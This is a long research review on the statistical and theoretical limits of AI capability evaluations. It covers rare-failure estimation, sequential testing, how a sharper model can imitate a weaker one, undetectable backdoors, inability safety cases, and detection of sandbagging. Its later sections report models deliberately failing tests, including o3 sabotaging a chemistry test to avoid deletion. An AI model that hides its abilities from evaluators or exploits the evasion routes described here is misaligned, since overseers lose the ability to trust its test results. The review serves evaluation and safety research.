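An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and over so many answers its mistakes add up, as they do in a battery of tests. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge had a lower error rate, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the increase could still come from its mistakes.

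Evaluators can estimate rare failures without millions of runs by using importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, and then give each bad answer less weight to correct for the alteration. The estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that answer under the real and altered models. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the real one gives it one time in 10,000. Each such answer then counts as 0.001 of a failure. In 500 tries the evaluator would see it about 50 times and arrive at the right rate, whereas 500 tries on the real model would probably show nothing.

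Angell and colleagues made their altered models by shifting the activations towards harmful answers. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure rates of around one in 10,000. But innocent rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

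Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the model's weights to make those events common. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the events that were easiest to check, which had probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. On the smaller of their two models, estimates from 128 samples each were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. An evaluator could still use such a crude estimate to tell whether a failure's probability is closer to one in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

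Their models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so much sampling. The method also has a weakness much like a shared blind spot. If the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the real model does, most estimates will leave out that kind of failure and come out too low. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators seldom get.

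Several other groups have tried different approaches:

- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically move effort towards half-finished answers that look likely to end badly, using the model's internal signals to choose them.
- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a ladder of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The paper also proposes a way to score methods that sometimes return an estimate of zero, which ordinary error measures handle badly.
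- *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs only ordinary access through an interface. It estimates how often prompts from a specified population lead to severe behaviour. Its estimates agreed closely with plain sampling where both were feasible, but it didn't validate them for much rarer events.
- *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) decides which prompts deserve more attempts after a quick first pass found nothing. This is the reverse of a chain, since the extra effort goes to the cases that looked clean.

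Instead of running a much larger test, evaluators can forecast its results from a small one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each question in a small test set was to produce a harmful answer. They then fitted a curve to the ten riskiest questions and extended it to estimate how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

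These results are useful to a developer planning a release, but Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same population as real ones, and their misuse experiments cover people who don't adapt their questions to the model's replies. A determined attacker adapts, so a forecast that is accurate for ordinary traffic could still greatly underestimate the risk from an attack.

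### Stopping early and testing again

Error rates also depend on what people do after seeing a result. Suppose a developer reruns a test whenever it flags the model, and counts the first clean result as a pass. The developer will then catch a dangerous model only if every attempt flags it. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and independent attempts, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time on one attempt, 49% within three and 89% within ten. Similarly, an evaluator who keeps testing a harmless model until something flags it makes a false alarm more likely. At a false alarm rate of 5% per test, ten independent tests will produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

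Stopping early can mislead in a similar way. A developer that plans 300 runs and stops after 100 clean ones can claim a limit of 3%, but not the 1% it had planned to show. Checking a p-value after every run causes a subtler problem. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is true. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that anyone who checks continuously and stops when the p-value looks significant is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on comparing robots' control programs, notes that many common forms of p-hacking, or manipulating data until it looks significant, work this way.

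Sequential statistics lets evaluators look at results early without this inflation. The older methods fix their rules in advance, and *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) builds on two of them to evaluate AI models: group sequential tests, which check the data at planned points against stricter limits, and Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) start from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. After each observation, they calculate the probability that this test would reject the null hypothesis at the full sample size, assuming the hypothesis holds for the remaining data. They stop once this probability is high enough.

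A newer family of methods treats testing as betting. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings from betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

For example, let the null hypothesis be that a model misbehaves in at least 1% of runs. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the rate is really 0.1%. Each clean run multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

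0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

so the evaluator can't expect to gain, and at higher rates the bet loses money on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, whenever the evaluator chooses to stop. Without any failures it takes about 330 runs to get there, slightly more than the 300 of the fixed test. One failure along the way raises the total to about 590. The evaluator may keep testing after a bad result, but has to carry the loss forward instead of starting again with a fresh stake.

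Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to auditors who choose each question based on earlier answers. They run two bets at once, one against the claim that the model performs acceptably on every sufficiently large group of questions, and one against the claim that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which the model doesn't. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

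Winning the first bet shows that the model has a weakness, while winning the second shows only that this auditor is not going to find one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the auditor's budget grows, a pass certifies the model only if the auditor's strategy would eventually converge on a failing group whenever one exists. The guarantee excludes groups below a chosen share of use, so it could fail to cover a dangerous answer to a handful of expert questions. Sequential methods correct for the choice of when to stop testing, but not for the omission of questions that nobody thought to ask.

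### How late would a warning come?

These calculations treat an AI system as either dangerous or safe, but capabilities grow, and evaluators want to notice when a system crosses a threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a theoretical model of detecting that crossing.

They place danger on a single scale, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the available tests are around each level. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. It is a lower bound because the model assumes that tests never give false alarms. If the true level is Y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some level z is

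F(z) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from z to Y.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between z and Y. If it comes to 3, the chance that they all miss is about e⁻³, or 5%. The same calculation gives about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs when the true failure rate is 1%.

The model gives two measures of failure. Bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true level. The paper calls it positive, but its formula subtracts the true level from the estimate, which makes the bias negative. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the size of the gap settles at 1/k. Detection lag is how far capabilities advance beyond a threshold before a test detects this. It is measured in time steps, with danger rising by one level in each step.

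Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with weak ones a quarter as sensitive. Their results imply that k is about 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones. They then lower the sensitivity of both to 0.1 above level 6, to model a case where nobody had the resources to write tests for greater dangers.

| Situation | Strong tests: chance of missing the crossing | Strong tests: average lag if detected | Weak tests: chance of missing the crossing | Weak tests: average lag if detected |
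|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity at all levels, threshold at 5 | Close to zero | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity drops above 6, threshold at 5 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | About 40% | 1.27 |
| Sensitivity drops above 6, threshold set well above 6 | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

The second row shows why the lag alone can mislead. The weak tests' average lag after the drop is 1.27 steps instead of 1.5, but only because the average excludes the 40% of cases in which no warning ever comes. In the last row, the strong tests lose their advantage completely because they measure the wrong range. Excellent tests for today's models could be almost useless at a threshold two levels higher.

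Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests at the threshold and tests near the current frontier. Evaluators who tested only at the threshold would have little idea how fast models were approaching it, and might take the lack of warnings as a reason to spend less. If they tested only near the frontier, their estimates would fall further behind. Bova and colleagues also recommend starting early, since a late start means building the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend. They expect competition to reduce the budget for new tests. Early spending could then keep the estimates accurate for some years before they suddenly failed, after everyone had learned to trust them.

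The model probably underestimates how often strong tests miss a crossing. It assumes that new tests at a given level are independent of the old ones, which is why the chance of a miss falls close to zero. If 10% of dangerous AI models were invisible to every test, that chance could not fall below 10%. Real dangers also don't fit neatly on one scale, since an AI model might be excellent at hacking and hopeless at biology. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they chose their numbers only for illustration.

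They also considered fitting the model to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but left this for later work, because it is hard to infer a test's sensitivity from its reported results. Medicine has a milder version of the problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that researchers often have only partial information about each test in a sequence, sometimes from different studies in different settings. But medical researchers can try a test on patients whose illness another method has confirmed. To measure sensitivity this way, AI evaluators need models known to have a capability the tests might miss, and they mostly have to build those models themselves.

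## Can any series of tests show that a capability is absent?

Calculations like those above need a figure for how often the tests miss a capability, and evaluators rarely have one. Without it, a model's failure on the tests leaves them with only a lower bound on what it can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited all of a model's capabilities.

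The gap can be large. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When researchers on Project Naptime gave it better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who had stopped at the first result would have reported that the model was poor at hacking.

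Even a success is limited evidence of what a model can do. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but it may do better or worse on the problems real attackers face, which aren't drawn from it.

Better elicitation can fix a poorly designed test, but it is less clear how much it helps when a model deliberately answers as a weaker one would.

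### A theory of what evaluators can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states this problem mathematically, describing the model and the evaluator by their partitions. A partition sorts all possible inputs into groups, and an agent can tell two inputs apart only if its partition puts them in different groups. A model is at least as sharp as its evaluator if it separates every pair of inputs that the evaluator separates.

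The theory has one main assumption, which is that an agent's reply depends only on the group it perceives the input to be in. An agent that can't tell two inputs apart must therefore give both the same reply. Two results follow:

- **Imitation from above.** A model at least as sharp as its evaluator can pass every test the evaluator is able to grade, as long as each question has an acceptable answer. It can also behave exactly like a model that draws fewer distinctions.
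- **Detection from below.** If a model confuses two inputs that have no acceptable reply in common, it will fail on at least one of them when the evaluator tries both.

Take four inputs, numbered 1 to 4, and an evaluator who can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4} but sees no difference within either pair. The evaluator sends each input and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as what it sent. Mahran calls this an echo test. Three models take it:

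| Input | Sharp model that imitates a coarse one | Coarse model that sees only the two pairs | Model that confuses 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies 1, passes | Replies 1, passes | Replies 1, passes |
| 2 | Replies 1, passes | Replies 1, passes | Replies 2, passes |
| 3 | Replies 3, passes | Replies 3, passes | Replies 2, fails |
| 4 | Replies 3, passes | Replies 3, passes | Replies 4, passes |

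The sharp model can tell all four inputs apart, but it answers as if it could not, and its replies match the coarse model's exactly. The coarse model cannot answer as if it could tell all four apart, because it confuses inputs 2 and 3. If it had replied 3 to both, it would have failed on input 2 instead of input 3.

A pass therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, but no upper bound. A failure is also hard to interpret. The model that confuses 2 and 3 can tell 1 from 2, which the evaluator can't, so one failure doesn't show that the model is weaker than the evaluator overall. A model that is able to pass could also fail on purpose. But an evaluator that treated every failure on this test as a sign of concealment would accuse the honest model that confuses 2 and 3 and clear the imitator.

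Real models also answer with some randomness, so a confused model might pass by luck. Mahran shows that the chance of passing on both confused inputs is at most 1/4, or at most 1/4ᵐ if the evaluator tries each input m times. With five tries of each, the chance is below one in a thousand. Repetition therefore helps to expose a model that appears more capable than it is, but not one that deliberately underperforms.

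### Why more rounds of testing don't expose an exact imitation

Choosing each question in light of the previous answers does not help an evaluator distinguish two models that would answer every question identically. The models give the same answer to the first question, so the evaluator has no reason to ask them different second questions, and the same holds for every later question. If the evaluator chooses at random, this argument still applies when the two models are compared under the same random choices. The two transcripts are therefore identical, and no way of scoring them can separate the models.

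Under Bayes' rule, the tests leave the odds between the two models unchanged. An evaluator who initially thought the imitator was a tenth as likely as the genuinely coarse model should still think so after a million questions.

A second evaluator can help if it draws a distinction that the first one misses. Suppose it can tell odd numbers from even. Together, the two evaluators can separate all four inputs, so the replies 1, 1, 3, 3 now fail on inputs 2 and 4. A model can pass the joint test only by showing that it can tell all four inputs apart. But the coarse model fails on the same two inputs as the imitator, so the evaluators still can't tell those two models apart. A second evaluator that also saw only {1, 2} and {3, 4} would add nothing.

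The second evaluator does better against a careless imitation. A sharp model might imitate the coarse one only closely enough to fool the first evaluator, and reply 2 to input 2. The second evaluator would see that the model had answered inputs 1 and 2 differently, and so could distinguish them.

An independent source of information can also help. For example, a model might report which of four situations, numbered 1 to 4, it is in, while a log it cannot alter records only whether the true number is odd or even. If the true situation is 1, the model can claim 3 without being detected, but a claim of 2 or 4 would contradict the log. If the evaluator checks all the sources against each other and the model can't influence the others, the model can hide only the distinctions that every other source misses.

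A model's written reasoning isn't independent in this sense, because the model writes both the reasoning and the answer. System logs are independent, and so are activations to the extent that the model cannot shape them. This is a good reason to give embedded evaluators access to logs as well as to the model. But a probe on activations can show that a distinction is absent only if it preserves all the information in the part of the model it reads.

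### How far to trust the theorem

The central claim needs little mathematics, because two models that behave identically must produce identical evidence. It is harder to know how often this describes a real model.

Mahran proves that a stronger model can imitate a weaker one, but doing so can be difficult. To copy the weaker model exactly, the stronger one has to predict its answer to every question, including its mistakes. This is trivial with four inputs and probably very hard across thousands of varied tasks. Even a failed imitation may not expose the model, because evaluators would have to know how a genuinely weak model behaves to recognise a fake.

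The theorem doesn't cover inexact imitation, which most real attempts would probably be, or models that carry memory from one test to the next, as many agents do. It also applies only while the model stays fixed. Fine-tuning a model or adding noise to its weights creates a different model, whose answers may reveal a capability that no questioning of the original could. Experiments are needed to determine how well such methods work in practice.

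The theory also fits language models awkwardly. A system that can copy its input word for word can, by definition, tell every input from every other, so Mahran has to count it as perfectly sharp however little it understands. For such a system, the first result covers almost any evaluator, leaving little for the second to cover. The theory does not address whether the model can use the distinctions it draws, which is what matters in this case. Mahran acknowledges this and limits his claims to discrimination, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient.

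This paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Its main practical conclusion still seems right: a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume the model is cooperating.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The imitator in Mahran's theory would have to work out for itself how to hide. A dishonest developer could build the hiding place instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. They proved two versions:

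- If secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can have a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs will find. Even an evaluator who can also query the original classifier cannot find a single input on which the two differ.
- For certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an evaluator with the weights and the training data. This version assumes that particular mathematical problems, including some about lattices, are too hard for any efficient method to solve.

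A method is efficient here if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The assumptions are standard in cryptography, so they are a safer basis than most claims about AI. But the theorem concerns classifiers trained by someone malicious. It doesn't show that a language model could develop such a backdoor by itself, and the white-box version covers only simple models, not those companies now release.

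Kaneko (2026) narrows the threat in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. This fits Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which the attack and the defender's reconstruction either both succeeded or both stayed at chance.

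This is reassuring about outsiders who slip bad data into a training set, but less so about developers, who also control the weights and the training randomness. The defender also needs examples of triggers, which an evaluator with no reason for suspicion won't have. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not finding out whether a backdoor exists.

Another response is to defend against backdoors without trying to detect them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it or having access to the weights. Whether this works depends on the structure of the correct answers. When it does, the model becomes safer to use, but that doesn't show it had no backdoor to begin with.

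A model may also behave differently in tests for a much more ordinary reason. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include almost no snow and whose buyer lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of test cases with the risky condition, δ its share in real use, L the extra harm it causes on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of tests. An evaluator who samples from the usual test cases will, in the worst case, misjudge the real risk by an average of at least

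(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the car always fails in snow, which occurs in one test in 10,000 but on half of real journeys. Even after 1,000 tests, the average error is at least 11 percentage points.

For an evaluator who chooses each test in light of earlier ones, the guaranteed error is far smaller, at (εL/4) × (1 − mε). With the same figures, it is a negligible 0.00002 or so. An evaluator who thinks of snow can include it in the tests. Srivastava recovers a large gap only by assuming, as in the backdoor theorems, that someone holds a secret the evaluator can't work out. In practice, the difficulty is mostly in thinking of which conditions to test, and outside evaluators with different experience may think of some that the developer left out.

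### Skills that become dangerous in combination

A model can also fail every test of a dangerous task while being close to success. Most such tasks have many steps, and small improvements on each step compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) models this simply by assuming that a system completes each step with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ.

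| Success per step | Success on a 20-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 97% | 54% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |

An evaluator who tested the steps separately might consider a rise in the per-step success rate from 90% to 97% modest, but it raises the success rate on the 20-step task from 12% to 54%. When per-step success rates are this high, small errors in measuring them can therefore cause large errors in predicting success on the whole task.

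The assumptions are crude, and relaxing them can make the problem worse. Suppose a model with 90% success per step gets a tool that reliably spots its mistakes and allows one retry. Its success per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing the 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%. Testing the model and the tool separately would miss this, because neither could reach 82% alone. A series of tests can easily miss such a combination if each stage covers one skill, or if the developer adds tools after the last stage.

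Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might also learn a missing skill during a task from the material it is working with, so a system that narrowly fails every component test could look safe and still be able to reach the required level. Evaluators can't feasibly test every combination of skills in advance, since twenty component skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, without counting variations in tools or order.

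However, the same arithmetic means that if a task has one step that the model cannot do and nobody can do for it, the model's other skills don't matter. Showing that such a step exists would be enough to establish that the model cannot complete the task, and arguments for safety often try to do this.

### Evidence short of proof

People can still reasonably conclude that GPT-2 can't run a cyberattack. Decisions about AI rarely require proof, and a model's failure on tests can be good evidence that it lacks a capability, though how good depends on the danger in question.

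To assess misuse risk, evaluators need to know only what people could get a model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle establish this if they were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous skills. Evaluators have some advantages, such as fine-tuning and access to versions without guardrails. They can probably outperform amateurs, but may not match a government with secret expertise and a large budget. They also lose their advantage if someone steals the weights, so this argument for safety depends on the developer's security.

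An evaluator also has to beat the attackers of next year, who may have better scaffolding, as well as those of today.

The argument is much weaker for a model that acts on its own goals, since it may be better at using its abilities than people are at drawing them out. Fine-tuning can help by training the model directly on the task it might be avoiding. But this requires examples of success, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody has them for skills beyond human ability or for attacks no one has thought of. Failed fine-tuning is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can't exploit known kinds of software flaw, but poor evidence that it can't exploit unknown kinds.

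Evaluators can also compare a model's score with the trend across other models. If its hacking score is about what its size and general ability would predict, this is some evidence that it isn't sandbagging, because a sandbagging model would need information about the trend to match it. A score far below the trend is a good reason to investigate further. But errors in the tests also affect the trend. If evaluators used poor scaffolding on every model, the whole trend line would be too low and would still look smooth.

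Developers also use trends to anticipate dangerous skills. They test for simpler "precursor" skills and, if those are missing, treat further training as safe for a while. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous skill may follow the simpler one in less time than the interval between tests, or arrive with it. Either way, no warning would come in time.

### What an inability argument has to assume

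*Safety Cases* (2024) defines an inability argument as the claim that AI systems are incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, and describes its usual structure. A red team, playing the part of attackers, lists the ways in which users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks that the AI should be able to do if it could carry out any of those plans. If the AI fails these tasks, the developer concludes that it is safe. The argument also assumes that the red team is about as good as its opponents at finding dangerous plans, that fine-tuning reliably draws out the relevant skills, and that the AI won't gain those skills later while in use.

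*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, argues that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had two abilities. It would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to avoid oversight, and it would need basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances well enough to use them. By this argument, a model that lacks either ability does not pose this danger.

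They wrote five challenges for stealth and eleven for situational awareness, and each model tried most of them 50 times. In one stealth challenge, the model acts as an email assistant that must make its user miss a meeting and then hide the evidence. In one awareness challenge, the model must discover that someone has disabled a database tool it needs, and switch the tool back on. The safety argument holds if a model passes fewer than four stealth challenges or fewer than nine awareness challenges. The most capable models passed two stealth challenges and three awareness challenges.

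The margin looks comfortable, but it depends on a chain of assumptions:

| Assumption | Support offered | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires both abilities | Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company | A single bad change may do great damage without much stealth |
| AI systems face oversight as strong as employees do | Companies are likely to use code review and security monitoring | This has to be true wherever the company uses the model |
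| The challenges are easier than real scheming | The researchers deliberately set them at a low level | Some of the human scores used for comparison come from only five people |
| The tests drew out the models' full ability | Researchers tuned the prompts for Gemini models | They reused those prompts for other developers' models |
| The models were trying | None | The researchers took no measures against sandbagging |
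| The result will last | The thresholds are meant to cover immediate successors | Developers are working to improve some of the same skills |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this argument that took six outside reviewers about four person-months. They praised its clarity and open tests, but found little evidence for the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They gave two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change that nobody was trying to hide got past ordinary controls and caused the harm.

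CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, because Knight Capital's loss of just over $460 million is below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. Google DeepMind could also reply that its argument covers scheming and not accidents. But a scheming model with permission to push a similar update might need to fool its overseers only once, so the reviewers' objection is serious.

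The results are less clear-cut than the totals suggest. On the email challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 65, while the top human participants averaged 76. Models also did much better on the awareness challenges when researchers told them about the relevant settings. Phuong and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models lacked awareness rather than the skill to act on it. That is fair, but it also means that a hint from a document or another agent might supply much of the awareness they lacked. All these models are now well behind the frontier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

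The lack of protection against sandbagging is the hardest problem to fix. A model with excellent stealth and awareness would be especially able to recognise these challenges and fail them deliberately, so the tests are least reliable for the models that matter most. Arguing that the models are too unskilled to sandbag doesn't help, because it assumes what the tests are meant to show. Phuong and colleagues note that sandbagging, unlike other kinds of sabotage, doesn't explicitly require getting past an oversight mechanism, so a model might manage it without the stealth that these challenges measure. Evidence from outside the tests, such as activations, fine-tuning or the record of earlier and weaker models, would have to support the assumption that the models were trying.

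*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first, but that models will eventually cross the thresholds and other arguments will be needed. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards can contain a dangerous model or that the model can be trusted not to use its abilities. That point may already have come for some risks. After METR's finding on small rogue deployments, the companies it studied can hardly rely on inability arguments alone.

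## How well do current methods find capabilities that a model hides?

An inability argument fails if the model held back during the tests, so evaluators need ways to find out whether it did. Researchers have tried many methods, mostly on models they had trained or told to underperform.

### Three causes of a low score

A model may score below its true ability because evaluators didn't try hard enough, because its developer trained it to hide the ability, or because it held back by its own choice.

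Weak elicitation is the best documented cause of a model scoring below its ability. For example, better scaffolding greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking in Project Naptime, and nothing suggests that the model had been hiding its skill. A model can also underperform for reasons evaluators wouldn't think to check. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) cites a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

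Researchers have often trained models to hide an ability, so a company could do it too. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions, but don't report that any AI company has done it. A developer might also do it by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only conceal it, and that training a model not to refuse may leave it covertly underperforming.

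The best-known case of a model choosing to underperform comes from 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour in Mistral Large. The model's instructions encouraged it to do its best on school maths problems, but during the task it read a developer's note implying that a model that did too well would not be deployed. It got a third of the problems wrong, and in one case wrote that it would give an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range.

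These cases are good evidence that models can sandbag without being told to, but weak evidence of how often they do, because in both the researchers gave the model a written motive.

### Models that unlock with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built test cases by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and like a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers then try to recover the hidden ability without the password. They can measure their success by comparing the model's score without the password to its score with it.

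Fine-tuning worked very well in these early experiments. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject often recovered hidden abilities in others, even when each subject had its own password.

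The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it outperformed the weaker model but often remained far below its full ability. An evaluator who can't produce expert answers could therefore fine-tune a model at length and still underestimate its ability.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise a good answer but no demonstrations. It was less reliable because the locked model has to produce some good answers before training can reward them. If the model solves one problem in 10,000, it has only about a 6% chance of succeeding even once in a round of 640 attempts, the number used by one of the methods.

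For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made some password-locked models harder to unlock by giving them a second kind of training, called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent. Taylor and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples can recover locked abilities. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), steering the activations largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

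Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried a wider set of methods on both types of model from the Elicitation Game. The "base" models below started from a version of Mistral that only continues text, and the "instruct" models started from one trained to follow instructions. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

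| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
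| Fine-tuning selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so some of these methods did no better than chance, and noise did much worse.

No method was best on all four models. An evaluator who relied on solved examples would have recovered the hidden ability in both password-locked models but missed it in both circuit-broken ones. Each score is only a lower bound, so it makes sense to try several methods and keep the best score. Even so, the best score on the last model was 39%.

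Ordinary fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, given the 2024 results. The most likely explanation is that multiple-choice questions need many demonstrations, and Niyigaba and colleagues were interested in methods that work with few, sometimes only four.

Programming is probably a harder test for prompting and steering than multiple-choice questions, where these methods only need to change one letter. A program can run to hundreds of words and fail because of a single mistake, so the method has to keep the model from hiding its ability throughout. In Greenblatt and colleagues' results, fine-tuning works better on programming than on multiple-choice questions, because the model learns far more from one worked program than from one correct letter. An evaluator who can only write prompts may therefore get a reasonable estimate of what a model knows about viruses,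 for example, but a poor estimate of whether it can write working attack code.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues proposed a test that needs no demonstrations. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to the model's weights and measures the score at each level. Noise should lower an honest model's score. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying skill, so that the score rises before it falls.

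They summarised each test with an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

Each test covered about 100 noise levels, with five random versions of the noise. The ratio rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported significance test on prompted sandbagging. A simple classifier using only the ratio distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones with an average accuracy of 96.2% on models it had not been trained on.

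On the maths problems that Mistral Large had deliberately failed, two noisy versions of the model raised the score from 20 to 30 out of 30. If each problem had an independent two-thirds chance of success, a perfect score would occur about once in 190,000 runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, even over several hundred attempts.

But the ratio can overstate how well a method works. A model that goes from 5% to 15% has a ratio of 3 and may still be hiding most of its ability. Picking the best of about 500 runs also inflates the ratio, because some runs score high by chance. Honest models reached ratios as high as 1.14 this way.

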